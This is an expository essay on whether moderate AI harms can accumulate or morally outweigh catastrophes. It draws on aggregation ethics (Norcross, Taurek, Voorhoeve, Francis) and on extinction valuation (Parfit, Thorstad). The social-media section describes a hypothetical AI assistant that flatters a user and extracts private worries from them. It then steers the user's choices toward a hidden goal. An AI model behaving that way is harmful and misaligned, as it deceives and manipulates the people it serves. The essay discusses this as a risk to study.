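Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly society repairs the damage. For example, a society might start with 100 points of capacity to handle shocks and lose 10 points to AI harms each year, while repairing some share of the damage left over from earlier years. If it repairs half, the lost capacity never rises above 20 points. If it repairs only a tenth, the loss passes 60 points in the ninth year and keeps climbing towards 100. If the society collapses after losing 60 points, the same yearly harms destroy it only in the second case.

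Under the accumulative hypothesis, damage also slows repairs, so a society could start in the first case and drift into the second. This is coherent, but testing it requires estimates of the repair rate and the point of collapse. Kasirzadeh provides neither, leaving the values of critical thresholds to later work and suggesting that expert judgement, past trends and continuous monitoring could help to set them. Until someone specifies a threshold, no recovery can count as evidence against the hypothesis, because its defenders can always say that society had not yet reached the critical point.

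*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) illustrates a more definite version with a model of adaptive capacity, roughly the ability to cope when conditions change. In the model, people maintain this capacity by exploring problems themselves, and AI assistance replaces some of that exploration. Below a critical level of assistance, capacity can settle at a high value, but only if it stays above a certain minimum. If a shock pushes it below that minimum, it declines to zero, even though the high value would still be sustainable if regained. Above the critical level, capacity collapses from any starting point.

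The threshold follows from this model's equations, so researchers could in principle estimate it. The model also implies that good current performance is a poor guide to resilience, because AI can keep performance high while people's own ability to adapt declines. But the result is theoretical, covers only one kind of capacity, and does not show where the threshold lies for a whole society.

Societies have recovered from wars, famines and pandemics far worse than any of the moderate harms discussed here, which is some evidence that they could recover from these too. But Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, because only societies that recovered can look back on their recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that failing institutions corrected themselves in the past partly because they could not run without people, and this reason for recovery would disappear if AI removed that dependence.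 Their argument applies much more strongly to disempowerment than to a wave of fraud or cyberattacks, where the usual means of recovery would still be available.

### What social media can tell us

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) look for evidence in social media, which people have used for years. They argue that safety tests usually check single AI responses, and so can miss harm that builds up over many conversations that each seem acceptable.

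In their main example, flattery leads to a loss of privacy, which makes manipulation easier. An AI assistant repeatedly agrees with someone who is in conflict with friends or family. The person feels understood, returns often and reveals more about private worries. If the company keeps that information without proper consent, the person loses privacy, and if the assistant uses it to steer the person's choices towards a hidden goal, the person is being manipulated.

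The studies they cite support parts of this account. Brady and colleagues found that social media users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of interaction with flattering AI affected whom people turned to for advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world relationships. Other results are less worrying. In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have been lonelier or more troubled to begin with. AI companions have also reduced loneliness, at least briefly.

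Li and colleagues present no new data, and they say that existing studies do not establish the full loop from flattery to manipulation. The evidence they cite makes it reasonable to suspect that small effects can build up in one person using one kind of technology. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about economies, governments and armies, and a study of chatbot users can't show that harm in one of these will spread to the others.

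Getting evidence of that kind would require comparing places that suffered two harms with places that suffered only one or neither. Suppose annual fraud losses are $10 per resident in ordinary towns, $14 in towns with mass layoffs, $13 in towns targeted by a disinformation campaign, and $20 in towns with both. Layoffs alone add $4 and disinformation alone adds $3, so without interaction, towns with both would lose $17 per resident. The other $3 is due to the interaction, provided that the towns were otherwise alike.

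## Can many smaller harms morally outweigh one great harm?

A $20 billion harm, like each of the ten in the running example, could take $2.50 from everyone on Earth or $100,000 from each of 200,000 families. Some philosophers think that enough losses of either kind could outweigh a death, and a few think that neither could. On a popular middle view, the families' ruinous losses could together outweigh a death, but the $2.50 losses could not, even if the world had a thousand times as many people. A total in dollars therefore can't settle the moral question, because it leaves out how much each victim loses.

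### Three positions

Full aggregation is the view that enough small harms can always outweigh a great one. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross 1997) defends even its least appealing consequence, that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to spare some vast number of people a mild headache. Norcross argues that most people already accept something close to this. A 50 mph speed limit across the United States would save many lives each year and make travel somewhat less convenient, yet few people think the government has a duty to impose one. Anyone who does think so must also consider whether it has a duty to impose a limit of 40 mph or 30 mph, or to ban private cars.

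At the other extreme, Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that the number of victims matters in itself. In his example, a doctor has a small supply of a life-saving drug. One patient needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance of survival. He would do the same if the larger group were fifty people. Sanders points out that this reasoning also calls for a coin toss between one person and a planet of ten billion.

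Taurek's reason is that nobody suffers the combined harm. When five people die, each loses one life, and the other four deaths don't make that loss any greater for them. If many people each have a minor headache, none of them has a migraine. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, but thinks it is a mistake to treat people the same way, since a death matters mainly because of what it means to the person who dies.

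Taurek thinks it could be permissible to save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, so his view doesn't require helping whoever has the most to lose. Some opponents of aggregation are stricter. Steuwer (2021) describes a "no aggregation" view in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, on which we compare people two at a time and never help someone whose claim is weaker. This rules out letting someone die to cure headaches, but Francis (2024) observes in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that we could not even say that sparing a million people a broken left leg matters more than sparing one person two broken legs.

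Limited aggregation, the middle view, holds that many harms can outweigh a greater one, but only if each of them is serious enough in comparison. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) summarizes a famous example that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon used to support this view. A worker in a television studio has fallen onto electric cables and is in agony. Turning off the power would help, but billions of viewers would miss the climax of the World Cup final. Scanlon thinks we should turn it off however many people are watching, but he also thinks numbers can matter when the harms are closer in size.

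According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined a way to combine the two ideas, and Alex Voorhoeve worked it out in detail. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve defends two widely shared judgements: that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but that we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm.

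### How Voorhoeve decides which claims count

In Voorhoeve's procedure, everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger if help would make a bigger difference to the person, or if the person would otherwise be worse off. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them all. We compare each claim with its strongest competing claim, discard those that are too weak to be relevant, and choose the option that satisfies the largest total of the remaining claims.

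Suppose a hospital can afford only one of three treatments. The strengths below are invented, since Voorhoeve doesn't provide a scale.

| Treatment | People helped | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a death | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevent the loss of a limb | 15 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Prevent a day's mild headache | 5 million | 0.001 | 5,000 |

Under full aggregation, the hospital should treat the headaches, because they have the largest total. Under Steuwer's "no aggregation", it should save the life, because that is the strongest single claim. Under Voorhoeve's procedure, the hospital discards the headaches and compares the limbs' total of 1,500 with the life's 1,000, so it should save the limbs. If only nine limbs were at stake, it should save the life. Adding more headaches would not change either answer.

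To decide whether a weaker claim is relevant, Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines the person who has it facing a stranger with the stronger claim. People may give their own interests extra weight, up to a point. They may use their own medicine to prevent their paraplegia even if a stranger will die without it, so paraplegia is relevant to death. They may not do the same to prevent a headache, so headaches are irrelevant to death. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, puts the same idea in terms of duty. If I would have a duty to put up with a headache to save your life, I can't complain when someone else saves your life instead of curing my headache, and neither can anyone else with a headache.

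The test is intuitive, but its results depend on how much we owe strangers. The more we owe them, the fewer harms are relevant to a death. Taurek admits that he doesn't know how to reconcile people who would expect someone to give up an arm to save a stranger's life with people who would not.

Voorhoeve's two judgements seem popular, at least among philosophers. In an online survey of 532 people, 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but that no number of headaches could. 31% said that neither could, and 4% said that both could, as full aggregation implies. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve accepts that they were probably not typical even of philosophers.

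A case from Oregon suggests that the public may feel similarly. In 1990, officials ranking treatments for the state's Medicaid programme by cost-effectiveness put tooth capping above treatment for appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal. The public was outraged. But the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that outrage at letting someone die to pay for dental work may come from simple compassion. The outrage also doesn't show that people would judge the same way however many teeth were involved.

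The deeper argument for limited aggregation is the "separateness of persons", the idea that each person has only their own life to live. Francis explains that this counts against full aggregation because, if we fail to prevent the headaches, many people will have a headache but nobody will have anything worse. The total harm is larger than a death only if we add together the headaches of different people, even though no one person experiences them all.

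This argument doesn't apply to several harms to the same person. Norcross describes fifty years of tasteless food, unfulfilling relationships, a tedious job, a draughty room and a permanent hangnail, and plausibly suggests that such a life might not be worth living, even though no part of it is terrible. If one person loses their job, savings and privacy because of AI, someone who believes in limited aggregation can therefore add the three losses together before asking whether the total is relevant to a death. We couldn't tell from separate estimates of fraud, unemployment and surveillance how often all three harm the same person.

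### From a death to a headache in small steps

The strongest argument for full aggregation starts from comparisons that most people find easy. Norcross's version, often called a spectrum argument, goes like this:

1. One death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations.
2. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries. This continues down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches.
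3. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
4. So one death is less bad than some number of mild headaches.

If there are ten steps of severity between death and a mild headache, and each step down requires ten times as many victims to be equally bad, then ten billion mild headaches are as bad as one death. That is a little more than the world's population, so a technology that gave everyone two mild headaches a year would cause more than enough in its first year.

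Anyone who rejects the conclusion by rejecting one of the steps has to accept that some harm is worse than any number of slightly milder harms. If death is that harm, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross thinks it is even less plausible that some injury less serious than death is worse than any number of slightly milder injuries.

Rejecting the third premise, transitivity, also causes a problem. Norcross imagines a driver who must steer a runaway trolley down one of three tracks. Depending on the track, the trolley will kill one person, break the legs of a million people, or give ten billion people a mild headache. If one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then every track is worse than one of the others, and a driver who wants to do what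 is best has no acceptable option.

If we accept full aggregation, we can keep all the premises, but we must also accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Taurek would reject the argument from the start, because he denies that five deaths are worse than one except from some particular point of view. But if we accept his view, we must also give up the ordinary judgement that a larger disaster is worse than a smaller one.

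Voorhoeve accepts the comparisons between neighbouring harms but denies that they can be chained together. Which claims are relevant depends on what else is at stake, so the right choice between two options can change when a third appears. Suppose that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, that a billion lost fingers outweigh the thousand cases, and that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If we must choose between helping the paraplegics and saving the fingers, we should save the fingers. If saving the dying person is a third option, the fingers no longer count, so we should help the paraplegics.

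Critics find it strange that saving the dying person, an option we won't take, should affect our choice between the other two. Voorhoeve replies with an example. Someone with a spare room may keep it empty for the sake of privacy rather than house an asylum seeker. But if they once promised a friend a long stay, and the friend now asks for it, they may no longer keep the room empty. They may either keep the promise or do something more important with the room, such as housing the asylum seeker. The promise therefore affects their choice between keeping the room empty and housing the asylum seeker, even if they don't host the friend.

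The example shows that an option nobody takes can matter, but it is less clear that this solves the problem. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's defence of such circular choices fails. The problem would be awkward for an AI regulator, which might rightly prefer preventing a billion small frauds to preventing a thousand serious injuries, then have to reverse its decision after learning of a way to prevent one death, even though neither decision prevents the death.

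### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation gives even stranger results when each side of a choice contains harms of different sizes. Hart illustrates the dilemma with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. One ward has a dying man, another has a thousand people who will each lose a finger, and the hospital can help only one ward. It should save the man, since lost fingers are irrelevant when a life is at stake. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia join the dying man's ward, and five people facing the loss of a limb join the other.

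The dying man's ward has gained more patients than the other ward, and their injuries are worse. Yet some versions of limited aggregation now favour the other ward, because when the harms are compared in pairs, the five limbs outweigh the life and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia. Hart agrees with Horton that this result is absurd and that we should reject any version that leads to it.

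A version that still favours the dying man's ward has a different problem. If the hospital made two separate decisions, it would choose the five limbs over the life, and the thousand fingers over the hundred cases of paraplegia. When it combines the decisions, it chooses the life and the paraplegia instead. Hart shows that every form of limited aggregation has this problem. If the groups are paired the other way, with the life against the fingers and the paraplegia against the limbs, the life and the paraplegia win. The combined decision therefore can't match both sets of separate decisions.

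Hart thinks we can accept this. A bookend is worth more as one of a pair, and a football team can lose to a team of weaker players who play well together. In the hospital, the dying man's claim makes the fingers irrelevant once the two compete, so combining the decisions changes what counts. Patrick Tomlin has argued that limited aggregation is inconsistent in other ways, and Mann defends it against these objections in *The relevance view*.

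Hart's reply seems to show that the view is coherent, but it has an uncomfortable consequence for adding up AI harms. A government that addresses fraud in one law and cyberattacks in another may correctly favour one group of victims each time, even though it should have favoured the others if it had decided on both together. Limited aggregation doesn't specify which decisions to combine, and under full aggregation this choice wouldn't matter.

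### Three islands in the fog

The problems grow when outcomes are uncertain. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) describes a ship carrying medicine to three islands. Without the medicine, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Lost arms are relevant to a death, and lost fingers to lost arms, but lost fingers are not relevant to a death. The 1,000 arms outweigh the death, and the million fingers outweigh the arms.

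Because of fog, the captain can't tell where the ship is. It is equally likely to be near island A with island B further off, near B with island C further off, or near C with A further off. In each case, the ship can reach only one of the two islands, and people on the more distant one would suffer a stressful delay.

Under limited aggregation, the captain should sail to the more distant island in each of the three positions, going past A to save the arms on B, past B to save the fingers on C, and past C to save the life on A. It seems to follow that the captain should head for the more distant island without waiting for the fog to lift. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever rule the captain follows, and heading for the nearer island avoids the delay of a longer trip. All 1,001,001 islanders would therefore prefer that the captain head for the nearer island.

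Supporters of limited aggregation must give up at least one of three principles. The first is that if an action would be right however the uncertainty turned out, it is right before we know how it turns out. The second is that we shouldn't choose an option that gives everyone a worse prospect. The third is that a given chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one. Kowalczyk thinks the third is the least plausible to reject. Full aggregation avoids the puzzle because it implies that the captain should save the million fingers on C rather than the life on A.

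People who keep the second principle usually judge by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (an *ex ante* view), while those who keep the first usually prefer to judge by the harms people end up suffering (an *ex post* view). The choice matters a great deal when one of the harms being compared is an unlikely catastrophe.

### A hundred Texans and eight million New Yorkers

In Francis's main example, 100 people in Texas will certainly die unless someone saves them, and eight million New Yorkers face a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them will die. We can save the Texans or remove the risk to New York. The expected number of deaths is 100 in Texas and 800 in New York, so full aggregation favours New York.

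On the standard ex ante view, we discount each New Yorker's claim by the probability of death. Each claim is then only one ten-thousandth as strong as a Texan's, which is presumably too weak to be relevant, so we should save the Texans. Many ex post views also imply that we should save the Texans, because the chance that anyone in New York will die is only 1 in 10,000, which makes the New Yorkers' claims weak. On all these views, the number of New Yorkers makes no difference, so we should save the Texans even if everyone in the world faced the same risk as the New Yorkers.

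Kowalczyk's ex post view is an exception. On this view, a claim's relevance is assessed separately in each possible outcome. In outcomes where the New Yorkers would die, their claims are as strong as the Texans', so they all count and the view favours New York. But Francis thinks this kind of view fails in other cases. Suppose Ted has a 99% chance of dying, and saving him would mean letting many other people break a finger. In the 1% of outcomes where Ted would have survived anyway, no stronger claim makes the fingers irrelevant. The view therefore implies that enough broken fingers would outweigh saving him.

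Francis objects to the standard ex ante view using a case about statistical lives. Suppose a lottery will kill exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random, and we can save either those 800 or Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante view says we should save Ted. But 800 people would then die, and Francis thinks the way the lottery chooses them can't justify letting that happen.

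Steuwer disagrees, and Francis reports two of Steuwer's arguments. The first is that preferring the 800, together with other plausible claims, leads to circular preferences. Francis answers that limited aggregation leads to circular preferences even without risk. The second is that describing the choice as one in which 800 people die assumes the ex post view, because it is equally a choice in which eight million people each face a tiny risk. Francis answers that both descriptions are true. This second answer seems to me only partly right as a matter of logic, but it is enough to shift the burden of proof.

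Steuwer also argues that the alternatives are worse. One is an ex post view that considers only the claim of whoever would be worst off in each outcome. It handles the lottery well, since somebody is certain to die. But some risks, including catastrophic ones, would kill either everyone exposed or no one. This view gives such a risk the same weight whether it threatens one person or eight million, and sore throats could take priority over removing it. Steuwer argues that counting everyone's claims in each outcome leads to other implausible results, and concludes that the difficulty of stating a good ex post view strengthens the case for the ex ante one.

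Francis also rejects ex post views because they fail to respect the separateness of persons. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, one of which is deadly. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so supporters of ex post views will say that we should stop the lottery rather than prevent 99 million broken fingers. But if only one player, Bill, held a ticket, we could certainly prevent the fingers instead. After all, people drive others to hospital for a broken finger, although driving carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. Bill's own risk is the same in both lotteries, so the fingers can become irrelevant only if we add the other players' risks to his. Limited aggregation was supposed to rule out adding risks in this way when deciding which harms are relevant.

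Francis's own proposal separates whether a claim remains relevant against a stronger one from whether it makes weaker claims irrelevant. The first depends on the worst that could happen to the person. The second depends on the person's expected loss, which also determines how much the claim adds to the total. A New Yorker with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying could still lose a whole life, so the claim remains relevant against a Texan's. The totals are then 800 expected deaths in New York and 100 in Texas, so we should protect New York.

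| Choice | Full aggregation | Standard ex ante | Common ex post | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 certain deaths, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of eight million | Eight million | 100 | 100 | Eight million |
| Ted, or 800 people chosen at random | 800 | Ted | 800 | 800 |
| 99 million broken fingers, or a lottery likely to kill one of 99 million people | Fingers | Fingers | Lottery | Fingers |

The last row is the hardest for Francis to defend. Horton finds it bizarre that enough trivial harms could outweigh the death of someone whose identity nobody knows yet, but no number of them could outweigh the death of a known person. Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and making these systems accounts for roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them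 causes 100 to 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that airlines must remove the screens, but many more would object if making them poisoned several known people with a rare allergy.

Others see such examples as a reason to abandon limited aggregation. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that one death is better than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that taking this risk is better than five million headaches. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Dougherty derives a similar conflict without ranking outcomes. If it is permissible to cure one person's headache at a one-in-a-billion risk to that person's life, it seems permissible to do the same for the next person. After enough repetitions, someone will almost certainly die to cure other people's headaches. Dougherty leaves open whether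 we should give up the ban on trading lives for headaches or our tolerance of tiny risks.

### Which AI harms can we add together?

Limited aggregation allows moderate harms to be added up when they include deaths or ruined lives. Deaths from ransomware attacks on hospitals are as relevant as any other deaths when weighed against deaths from a pandemic. A family that loses $100,000 to fraud probably has a relevant claim too, since most people would not expect it to give up that much to save a stranger. Someone who could save a stranger for $2.50 would have a duty to pay, so losses of that size can't count against a death that is certain.

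Many losses fall in between. A person who loses $5,000 or spends six months looking for work may have a relevant claim, depending on how much they have left and how much people owe to strangers. Applying limited aggregation therefore requires knowing how losses are distributed among people, which estimates of total cost usually leave out.

Even a trivial harm can be serious for a few of its victims. Voorhoeve makes this point about colds, which sometimes lead to life-threatening lung infections. If a billion people each lose $10 to an AI scam, and one in 100,000 misses a rent payment and becomes homeless as a result, 10,000 people lose their homes. Those 10,000 losses may be serious enough to weigh against a death, even if the others are not. If small harms also make a catastrophe more likely, the added risk of death counts under any of these views.

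The ex ante view's priority for certain deaths matters less for AI than Francis's example suggests, because nobody knows in advance who most victims of moderate harms will be. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing 80 million of the world's eight billion people, and a set of moderate AI harms will certainly kill 400,000. If everyone is equally exposed, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in the pandemic and a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from the moderate harms. No one has a claim like the Texans', so the ex ante view agrees with full aggregation that preventing the pandemic is better. It would favour preventing the moderate harms only if we could already identify some of the people they would kill.

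Uncertainty also weakens the rule that annoyances never count. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of about a day and a half. On both the standard ex ante view and Francis's, a risk that small may not make a bad headache irrelevant, so enough headaches could outweigh it. A 10% chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of four years, which would make almost any annoyance irrelevant. So whether billions of annoyances can count against an AI catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is to kill each person, at least if we don't ignore very small probabilities.

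These views compare the claims of people whom a decision would help or harm. Many philosophers believe that extinction is also bad because it prevents future people from existing. If they are right, comparing claims leaves out part of what is at stake. When humanity would survive a catastrophe, limited aggregation allows many serious harms to outweigh it, depending on how many victims there are and how much each loses.

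## Is human extinction worse than any sum of smaller harms?

Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent all future births. If only the deaths of the living matter, 80,000 disasters that each killed 100,000 people would be as bad. If 100 trillion future lives matter just as much, it would take about a billion such disasters. Limited aggregation allows either sum, because every loss being added is a whole life. The disagreement is mostly about how many future people there would be, and how bad it is if they never exist.

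### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Coghlan reports in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* that Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

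Counting only deaths supports most people's view. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the 100% war would kill only 80 million more. But Parfit was thinking about what comes afterwards. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes a passage in which he notes that civilization is a few thousand years old, while the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed. Survivors of the 99% war could still have the rest of that history.

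### How much do future lives count?

A simple formula for the loss from extinction is

L = N + w × F

where N is the number of people alive, F is the number who would otherwise have lived later, and w is how much the loss of one future life counts compared with one death today. Ten billion people per century for a million years would make F 100 trillion. If w is 1, the future accounts for more than 99.99% of the loss. Even if w is only 1/100, the future counts for 125 times as much as everyone alive.

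Some philosophers set w at zero. On their "neutral" view, it is good to improve people's lives but not to create more happy people, so nobody is worse off for never having existed. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would still mean billions of premature deaths, so even fairly small reductions in its probability could be worth a lot. But a 1% chance of extinction would then be equivalent to 80 million deaths, or 800 disasters that each kill 100,000 people, which moderate harms could match over a century.

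Smaller harms could not match the extinction risk if w is 1 and F is 100 trillion, because a 1% chance of extinction would then be equivalent to a trillion deaths, over a hundred times the number of people alive.

Extinction might also be uniquely bad for reasons that don't depend on counting lives. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes the view that humanity itself is worth conserving, as other valuable things are. Coghlan mentions the loss of future science and art, while Parfit was especially concerned about the loss of future progress in ethics. These losses are hard to express as a number of deaths, so people who care mainly about them may reject the formula.

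The formula also assumes that future lives would be good. Late in life, Parfit considered whether the good in human history would outweigh the suffering. Mogensen reports that Parfit leaned towards yes but did not settle the question.

### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but argues that common estimates of F are far too high. For example, he criticizes a calculation by Nick Bostrom, which assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years and that each lives for a century. That gives 10 million billion future lives, and Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

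The multiplication is correct, but it treats the reduction as a 1 in 100 million chance of securing all of those lives. To secure them, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk of extinction were the same in every century, even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long would require a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), but many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

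In *High risk, low reward*, a companion paper, Thorstad uses a model from Ord to show what such a high risk implies. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and each century that humanity survives has the same value. The expected number of centuries survived is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4. If humanity gets through this century, the expected total rises to five, because four more are expected after it.

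Halving this century's risk, from 20% to 10%, therefore adds a 10% chance of five more centuries, which is worth half a century of human life. If the risk were 2% per century, surviving this one would be worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk would add only a 1% chance of them, which is also worth half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century, whatever the initial risk.

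The correction can change practical conclusions. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion reduced biological extinction risk by 1%. In their most favourable model, the cost was between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes and assumes that the spending helps only in this century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

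Thorstad's other main objection is that there may be relatively few future people. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if those rates settle at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

The table shows how many disasters, each killing 100,000 people, would match extinction under different assumptions about the future.

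| Future lives lost | Future lives count for nothing | Each counts 1/100 | Each counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion (birth rates stay low) | 80,000 | 83,000 | 380,000 |
| 40 billion (10 billion people per century, 20% risk in each) | 80,000 | 84,000 | 480,000 |
| 1 trillion (the same population, 1% risk in each century) | 80,000 | 180,000 | 10 million |
| 100 trillion (the same population for a million years, no later risk) | 80,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

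Thorstad's figures matter a great deal if the risk stays constant, but it may not. After *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023) presented the argument on a forum, Joe Benton replied that humanity may be in a short dangerous period before a much longer safe one. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries. Halving this century's risk is then worth 1,000 centuries instead of half a century. Even someone who gives this scenario a 1% chance should value the reduction at about ten centuries.

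In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that the expected number of future people may be infinite. That would make extinction worse than any finite sum of smaller harms. But a commenter, Arepo, objected that if a remote possibility gives one choice infinite expected value, it gives every other choice infinite expected value too, so comparing expected values no longer helps anyone decide.

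Thorstad replies to objections like Benton's that assigning a probability to a safe future is not an argument for one, especially if technology causes the risk and keeps advancing. It is reasonable to ask for an argument, but the lack of one doesn't justify a probability close to zero. The case for extinction being vastly worse than moderate harms probably still holds, but it depends almost entirely on a safe period that nobody has shown to be likely.

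### Would humanity recover from a smaller disaster?

Parfit's argument also depends on the survivors of a 99% war eventually rebuilding the population. Suppose there would be 100 trillion future lives without a war. If the population recovers quickly, the 99% war prevents few of those lives, while extinction prevents them all. If the population stays at 1% of its former size permanently, the 99% war prevents 99 trillion lives and extinction prevents only one trillion more. Most people would then be right that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

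Alexandrie and Eden show that in standard population models, a population isn't guaranteed to recover from a disaster. In the Malthusian model, people have more children when there is more land and food for each person, so the population returns to its old level. In a second model, social norms determine family size, so a disaster gives people no particular reason to have more children. In a third, parents weigh the economic costs and benefits of children, and the population can eventually shrink by a larger share than the disaster killed.

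Moderate harms can also reduce the number of future lives. A disaster that killed 1% of people and left the population 1% smaller for the rest of history would reduce the expected number of future lives by as much as a 1% chance of extinction.

Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution, because their result requires the causes of fertility to stay stable far into the future. This seems doubtful. A population that grew by only 0.1% a year would be a hundred times larger after about 4,600 years, a small part of a million-year future.

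### What the public thinks

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction about most people. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying.

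Some participants saw versions in which the victims were zebras, or the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Others saw a "salience" version, with a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In a "utopia" version, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than today in every way.

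The table gives the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

| Version | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
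| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages leave out people who did not give the expected ranking, but the sample sizes include them and cover all versions. Only 65 of the 99 Oxford students who saw the basic version gave the expected ranking. In the United States sample, the effect of the sterilization version was not statistically significant.

Parfit was right about what most people believe. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term, and the salience result supports this. But the utopia version changes several things at once, since recovery is guaranteed and the future is wonderful. In a separate survey, 183 Americans expected on average that the future would be about as good as the present. Some people who didn't share Parfit's view of extinction may have thought about the future and expected less from it.

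The same team ran the US and Oxford replications, and no independent group appears to have repeated the three-way comparison. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. In three samples from the United States and China, 66% to 70% of participants said yes, compared with 78% in the earlier American survey.

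Survey answers about priorities depended on how the question was asked. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Teaching participants to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change how they prioritized reducing extinction risk. These surveys are therefore weak evidence for any particular value of w.

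### Moderate harms as risk factors

A moderate harm may matter mainly because it makes extinction more likely. Ord calls something that raises existential risk in this way an existential risk factor. A war between great powers, a possibility that Ord discusses in *The Precipice*, could kill millions directly and also make nuclear or biological catastrophe more likely. The expected harm is

D + Δp × L

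where D is the direct harm, Δp is the change in the probability of extinction, and L is the loss if extinction happens.

Suppose AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids kill 100,000 people and leave governments less able to cooperate, which raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. If only the eight billion people alive count, the added extinction risk is equivalent to 800,000 deaths, for a total of 900,000. If 40 billion future lives also count fully, the added risk is equivalent to 4.8 million deaths, and with 100 trillion future lives it is equivalent to about 10 billion. So even on the neutral view, or with Thorstad's 20% risk in every century, the added extinction risk does much more harm than the attacks do directly.

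Nobody can measure such a small change in probability. Experts at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, while a more recent survey of 80 experts gave 6% for this century. These estimates differ by 13 percentage points, which is 1,300 times the change in the example. Yet if only living people count, an increase of 1 in 80,000 would make the indirect harm equal to the 100,000 deaths.

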